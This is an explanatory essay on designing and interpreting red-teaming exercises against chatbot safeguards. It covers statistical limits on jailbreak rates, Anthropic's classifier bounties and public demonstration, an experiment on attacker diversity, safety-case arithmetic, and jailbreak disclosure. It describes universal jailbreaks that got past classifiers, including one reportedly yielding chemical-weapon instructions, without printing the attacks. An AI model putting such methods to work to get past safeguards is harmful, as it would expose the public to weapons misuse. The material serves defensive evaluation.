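A complete statement can be short and needn't reveal anything about the attack. An organiser could write that six experts, each with at least three years' experience, worked separately on the released system through the ordinary chat window and could use any public jailbreak. Four each found a universal jailbreak for the same 50 requests, after 5, 8, 11 and 19 hours of active work, and the other two stopped after 20 hours without one. The median time is 11 hours. Another organiser could repeat the exercise on a different system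 and compare the two survival curves.

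## Planning a red-teaming exercise and deciding when to stop

An organiser who has paid for 3,000 hours of attacks and seen no success has to decide whether to buy more. If successes arrive at a constant rate and none occurs in *H* hours, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/*H* per hour. After 3,000 hours without a success, the rate could therefore still be as high as about one per 1,000 hours.

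An organiser can also use the formula to set a budget. Showing that the rate is below one per 5,000 hours takes 15,000 hours without a success, which costs $1.5 million at $100 an hour. One success raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/*H*, and a second raises it to about 6.3/*H*. If the team succeeds once in 15,000 hours, the organiser can claim only that the rate is below about one per 3,200 hours.

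Even a low success rate can mean many jailbreaks after release. If people spend 50,000 hours a month attacking a chatbot, one success per 1,000 hours is 50 jailbreaks a month, and other attackers can copy any that are published.

### A bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic had outsiders test its constitutional classifiers twice, so we can check the formula against the second test. Sharma and colleagues first ran a private bug bounty, and in February 2025 Anthropic then held a week-long public demonstration of a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers. The table combines the bounty figures from Sharma and colleagues with figures from Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the classifiers, which it updated after the demonstration.

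| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited and 800 applicants | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader at each level |
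| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the one universal jailbreak was found during the bug bounty. It was probably found during the public demonstration instead, because the paper on the bug bounty reports no universal jailbreaks.

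The bounty's result is consistent with up to one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, or about 2.4 in the 3,700 hours of the demonstration. The demonstration produced one, well within that limit, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two systems probably differed a lot. The bounty's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate at which few companies could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues also describe updated classifiers for chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration covered the same subject and came after that update, so it probably used the newer kind of classifier.

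Participants in the demonstration had an easier task in some ways. They needed eight answers on one subject instead of ten on several, and they quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it.

### Was the rate constant?

Nobody passed all eight levels of the demonstration in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two had jailbreaks that didn't meet its criteria for being universal.

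If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day, when no one had yet finished. The 3/*H* formula would then have given an upper limit of one finisher per 880 hours. Four participants finished in the remaining 1,060 hours, or one per 265 hours, which is more than three times that limit.

The formula failed here because the rate wasn't constant. Everyone started in the same week and had to pass seven levels before reaching the eighth, so finishing on the first day was very unlikely. Anthropic also added the prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort later in the week. Some participants may have improved with practice, but the daily totals aren't enough to separate these explanations.

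The total hours spent on a red-teaming exercise can be misleading when an attack takes a long time to build. If a jailbreak takes more than 20 hours to build, 150 people working 20 hours each will log 3,000 hours without a success, even if all of them would have succeeded in the twenty-first hour. The organiser should therefore report the total alongside the number of people who worked more than 10, 50 and 100 hours.

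### Did every hour count?

The formula also assumes that different people's hours are independent. If 100 participants each spend their first ten hours trying the same published jailbreaks, those 1,000 hours provide little more information than one person's ten hours.

A red-teaming exercise also needs participants who make a real effort. The bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is low for an expert, although the hope of winning $15,000 might have made some people work harder than that average suggests. Participants also got paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. In later bounties, Anthropic excluded queries from participants whom the classifiers blocked less than 5% of the time, because some might have joined only for free access to the model.

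The number of participants in the demonstration needs a similar check. Anthropic reports that 339 people tried to break the system, but its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count appears to leave out anyone who tried and failed at that level. Including them would raise the number of unsuccessful attackers and possibly the number of hours.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and repaired weaknesses. If an organiser repairs the system partway through, the hours in the 3/*H* limit have to be counted from zero again. Suppose a team finds one jailbreak in its first 1,000 hours, the owner blocks it, and the team finds nothing in the next 1,000 hours. The limit for the repaired system is one per 333 hours, based on the second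 period alone. Treating all 2,000 hours as if they had produced no jailbreaks would give one per 667 hours, half the limit that the evidence supports.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. He is right that "none in 4,720 hours" applies only to the strictest end point, since nine reports passed on at least seven questions. An organiser can meet the objection by choosing two or three thresholds in advance and giving a limit for each.

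### What later versions reported

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on four successive systems. The first screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs separately, like the system in the original bounty. The second checks each answer together with the question. The third uses a classifier that takes little compute to select conversations for a better classifier to check, and the fourth replaces that first classifier with a monitor that reads the chatbot's internal activity. In the table, a "high-risk" attack is one that got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal attack is one that got adequate answers to all eight.

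| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk attacks | Of these, universal | Reported hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screening | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27, average for the universal ones |
| Joint screening | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the universal one |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33, average for all five |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30, for the only one |

The first row considerably qualifies the original result. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against separate screening in the first bounty, but attackers found four against a later, much less restrictive implementation.

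Anthropic estimates that people spent 1,736 hours red-teaming the final version. They found no universal jailbreak, but the rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours. This is a weaker guarantee than the original bounty gave for the prototype because people spent fewer hours on the final version, even if it is the better system. They found one high-risk attack, so the upper limit on the rate of such attacks is about one per 370 hours.

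Anthropic prefers to compare high-risk attacks per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last. This adjusts for differences in effort, but the last figure depends on a single attack. Even if the first and last systems were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance of the last system having such a small share of the 14 attacks. The terms also changed for the last two systems, when Anthropic replaced four of the questions, showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward.

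The paper also reports that the final version had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. That comparison favours a system with one successful attack over a system with 13. If attack times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take a little over two hours on average.

An exercise that finds no attack puts an upper limit on the success rate only for people like its participants, with tools like theirs. Participants in the paper's bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in more than half a million queries, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that it said generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

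### More hours or more people

An organiser with a fixed budget can hire a few people for months or many people for a few days. Research on software gives two reasons to expect diminishing returns from simply adding hours.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied public bug-bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They attribute this to each person's particular skills and habits, which reveal some bugs and miss others. A newcomer with different habits can find bugs that the regulars would have missed however long they looked, a benefit that programme managers call fresh eyes.

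Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied programs that search for flaws in software by sending it enormous numbers of varied inputs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find known flaws. But for the number of new flaws found in the same time to grow linearly, the number of machines must grow exponentially. These findings come from more than four years of computing time on nearly 300 open-source programs.

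A simple model shows why. Suppose a system has one weakness that takes an hour to find on average, another that takes two hours, another that takes four, and so on, doubling each time.

| Hours of searching | 10 | 20 | 40 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found, on average | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Testers find one more weakness each time they double their effort. If they increase it 128-fold, from 10 hours to 1,280, they find only seven more. But 128 searchers could find any particular known weakness 128 times as fast as one. So if a second team quickly rediscovers the first team's attacks, that is poor evidence that few others remain.

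These results apply only partly to jailbreaks. A fuzzing program doesn't get tired or learn from a colleague, and its machines are interchangeable, so a hundred machines can do a hundred hours' work in one hour. People differ in what they try, so adding a new person should help more than another hour from someone who has run out of ideas, although the new person first has to learn the system. In a bug bounty, the owner usually fixes each bug and pays only the first person to report it, so regular participants find less in later hours partly because the easy bugs are gone. A chatbot that isn't updated during testing keeps its easy weaknesses. A language model also may not have a countable list of weaknesses, since small changes in wording can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

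The best way to divide a fixed number of hours among red-teamers depends on how long they need to get started. Suppose one person in ten has the right background to find a particular jailbreak and would take ten hours on average. One randomly chosen person with 100 hours has a 10% chance of finding it. Ten people with ten hours each have a 48% chance between them, because at least one is likely to have the right background. If everyone first needs 20 hours to learn the system, ten people with ten hours each have no chance. The best use of the 100 hours is then three people with 33 hours each, who have a 20% chance.

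Participants told Anthropic that discovery took them roughly 30 to 100 hours, which suggests that short sessions would miss many of the attacks that matter against a strong system. An organiser should probably add people only if everyone would still get several dozen hours.

### How learning can narrow a search

People who find an attack that works tend to reuse it, as did the competition participants who filled successful templates with new requests. Reuse makes each person more productive, but the team as a whole may explore less. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) measured both effects with automated attackers. It trained one language model to attack another and rewarded the attacker only for success, while the defending model also learned from the attacks.

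Tava ran the training three times, with 24 updates to the attacker in each run. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests. A separate program placed every attack in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings are close together. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same request, compared with the distance before training.

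During training, the attackers' first-try success rate against the original, untrained defender rose in every run, from 0–4% to 58–85%, even as their attacks became more alike. The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their diversity, and one family of attacks grew from 14% of successes to 63%.

Part of the loss of diversity came from the attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to lie closer together in this space. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, with much wider margins of error. In two of the runs, diversity rose at first, in one case by two thirds after two updates, so an early check could have suggested that training was broadening the search.

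Tava planned a longer experiment but ended it after seeing that the latest measurements met the criterion for lost diversity in all three runs. The budget was also a consideration. Stopping at a favourable moment can exaggerate an effect. The cause of the narrowing is also uncertain, because no comparison run kept the defender unchanged. The experiment doesn't show that the narrower attackers missed weaknesses that the original ones would have found.

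Tava did not test human teams. People get bored, want to impress colleagues and sometimes try an odd idea for fun, which could keep their attacks more varied than those of a program trained only to succeed. But they also copy each other, which these three programs couldn't do. The experiment is a good reason to measure diversity in human teams, but we can't use it to predict that they will lose 37% of it.

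One way to keep a search broad is to rotate people between systems, so that each system gets testers who are new to it. But people who move after 20 hours may leave just as they are becoming useful. Moving them after 50 or 100 hours, or when their successful attacks stop being new, wastes less of what they have learned.

Separate teams can't copy each other, so they are more likely to try different ideas, but they will also spend time rediscovering the same attacks. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams have missed. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and another finds six, four of which are the same. The first team found four of the second team's six, or two thirds, so its eight are probably about two thirds of a total of 12. Together the teams have found ten, which leaves about two. This method, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a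 lake, assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones first, so the number remaining is probably higher.

Rewarding new families of attack addresses the narrowing most directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a bounty that instead paid more for universal attacks, less for narrow ones and 5% extra for each especially detailed answer. This makes sense if the organiser wants the most dangerous attack, but it encourages a participant with one good method to keep refining it. A bonus for the first attack in each family would encourage exploration, though participants would try to pass off small variations as new families. The safest arrangement seems to be a fixed bonus on top of the main reward, with a person judging novelty.

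Clymer and colleagues recommend diverse red-teamers but also suggest dropping contractors who perform much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. These recommendations can conflict, because someone who tries unusual approaches may fail for weeks before finding an attack nobody else would have thought of.

### How attack times enter a safety case

The number of hours an exercise needs depends on the decision it supports. For example, developers can use a safety case to justify releasing a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of causing the harm in question. If it is capable, the developer has to argue that the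 safeguards prevent misuse.

Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind. In it, a developer wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm from novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

1. Experts in the relevant danger choose a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
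2. Red-teamers try to get those requests answered, and the developer draws each one's curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, with added time for account bans.
3. The developer combines the curves and extends them into an estimate of *E(r)*, the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.
4. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected one.
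5. The developer adds *E(r)* to the time that a novice would need with the unprotected assistant, and calculates how many would still persist long enough to succeed.
6. After release, red-teaming continues, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the threshold.

Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time people spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm is

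*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*.

Safeguards affect *p(t)* by delaying it. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day with an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r/Q* days. With safeguards, they reach the same chance of success only after *r/Q + E(r)* days. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if nobody had the assistant at all. (The paper's formula for that last case contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which looks like a misprint.)

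Suppose a harmful project takes 100 requests to an AI assistant, made at five a day, and novices attempt it ten times a year. A fifth of those who get all 100 answers succeed. Without the assistant, there would be 0.1 successes a year.

| What the safeguards require | Days in total | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
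| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak | 30 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Half a day to find a new jailbreak for each request | 70 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In this example, the system that takes ten days to break is more dangerous than the one that takes half a day, because its jailbreak works for everything afterward. Ranking the systems by time to first success would reverse that order, which is a good reason to collect the whole curve. If someone publishes the universal jailbreak, the total drops back to about 20 days and the safeguards add almost nothing.

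If no one succeeds during the exercise, step 3 has nothing to extend, but the developer can use the 3/*H* limit instead. For 3,000 hours without a success, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours. A lone attacker working eight hours a day would then need at least 125 days on average, assuming the rate is constant. But at that maximum rate, 100 hobbyists working ten hours each would also produce one success on average, and the novice could wait for them to post it. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting red-teamers search the internet and even buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice could.

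Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and nobody can block it. With their example values, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to complete their projects. A developer that can respond within one month is therefore fast enough. They acknowledge that this reasoning would not work for a harm that takes only a few requests or a few days.

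Sharma and colleagues make a cruder estimate by treating a scientific process as a chain of steps. They assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps. The chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is then 0.6%. However, the steps may not be independent, and an attacker who lacks one answer can look for it in a textbook or ask another model.

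Clymer and colleagues' approach is useful because it requires a developer to state how many hours of red-teaming would be enough. Its weakness is that the other inputs are probably less reliable than the hours. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a catastrophe or how long they would persist, and a tenfold error in either matters more than another 1,000 hours of red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious choices throughout, but warn that making every choice too cautious will produce a stream of false alarms.

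### Setting the stopping point in advance

Stopping after a period without a successful attack, as teams are often tempted to do, can end an exercise while the system is still easy to break. Suppose successes arrive at random, one per 100 hours on average, and the team works 40 hours a week. The chance that any given three weeks pass without a success is 30%, so a rule of stopping after three such weeks would often end the exercise too early.

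A better plan sets the number of hours before work begins, based on the rate that the safety case has to rule out, and includes a minimum for each person. The organiser can add a rule for extending the exercise, such as another 500 hours if any attack succeeds in the final quarter. If the money runs out first, the report should give the limit that the completed hours support and explain why the exercise ended. Clymer and colleagues would keep part of the red team working for as long as the system is in use, because outside attackers grow in number after release and keep learning.

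### When to publish an attack

Once a team has found an attack, the organiser has to decide whom to tell. Telling the developer speeds up the repair, and publishing the attack may speed it up further. But publishing it also lets other attackers reuse in minutes what would have taken them hours to find.

The harm before a repair is roughly the number of misuses per day multiplied by the days until the repair, so immediate publication helps only if it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it increases misuse. Suppose a few people already know the attack and use it twice a day in total, and the developer needs 30 days to block it after a private report. That makes 60 misuses. If publication cuts the repair time to three days but raises misuse to 100 a day, there are 300. At that rate, publication would reduce the harm only if the developer blocked the attack within about 14 hours.

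The calculation favours delayed release only if private reports lead to repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they often don't. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete channels for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

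Secrecy also leaves other developers' customers unprotected. An attack that works on one company's model may work on several others, but a researcher bound by a non-disclosure agreement may not be allowed to warn their developers. Governments and the public can't tell how often attacks succeed or how long repairs take. Developers decide themselves how serious each report is, and they have a commercial reason to play it down. These are the best arguments for fuller release, and the threat of publication also gives developers a reason to make repairs quickly.

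Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to delay publishing a powerful jailbreak, because criminals could use it before it is fixed. They would follow the long-standing practice in computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret for a limited period, usually a few months, and can then publish. During that period, researchers could still tell governments and other affected developers. Afterward, they could describe the attack in general terms without releasing the full prompts or the harmful answers. An independent body would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and publish how long each took to fix the problem. CERT/CC, a US centre, has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI systems into its process.

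Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better channels and public credit. Their proposal is still a sensible compromise, but the deadline is its weakest point. A software company can usually close a specific flaw, but blocking one jailbreak may leave close variants working. Similarly, the same text often broke into Tensor Trust accounts again after they had been repaired. Google has said that such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. For an open-weight model, there may never be a safe date for releasing the full attack, because nobody can repair copies people have already downloaded.

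A deadline would work better if it depended on a test. Before publication, people who hadn't seen the attack could get the planned public description and a fixed number of hours to recreate the attack against the repaired system. If they succeed in minutes, the description reveals too much or the repair is too narrow. If they need about as long as the original discoverer did, publishing the description gives attackers little help.
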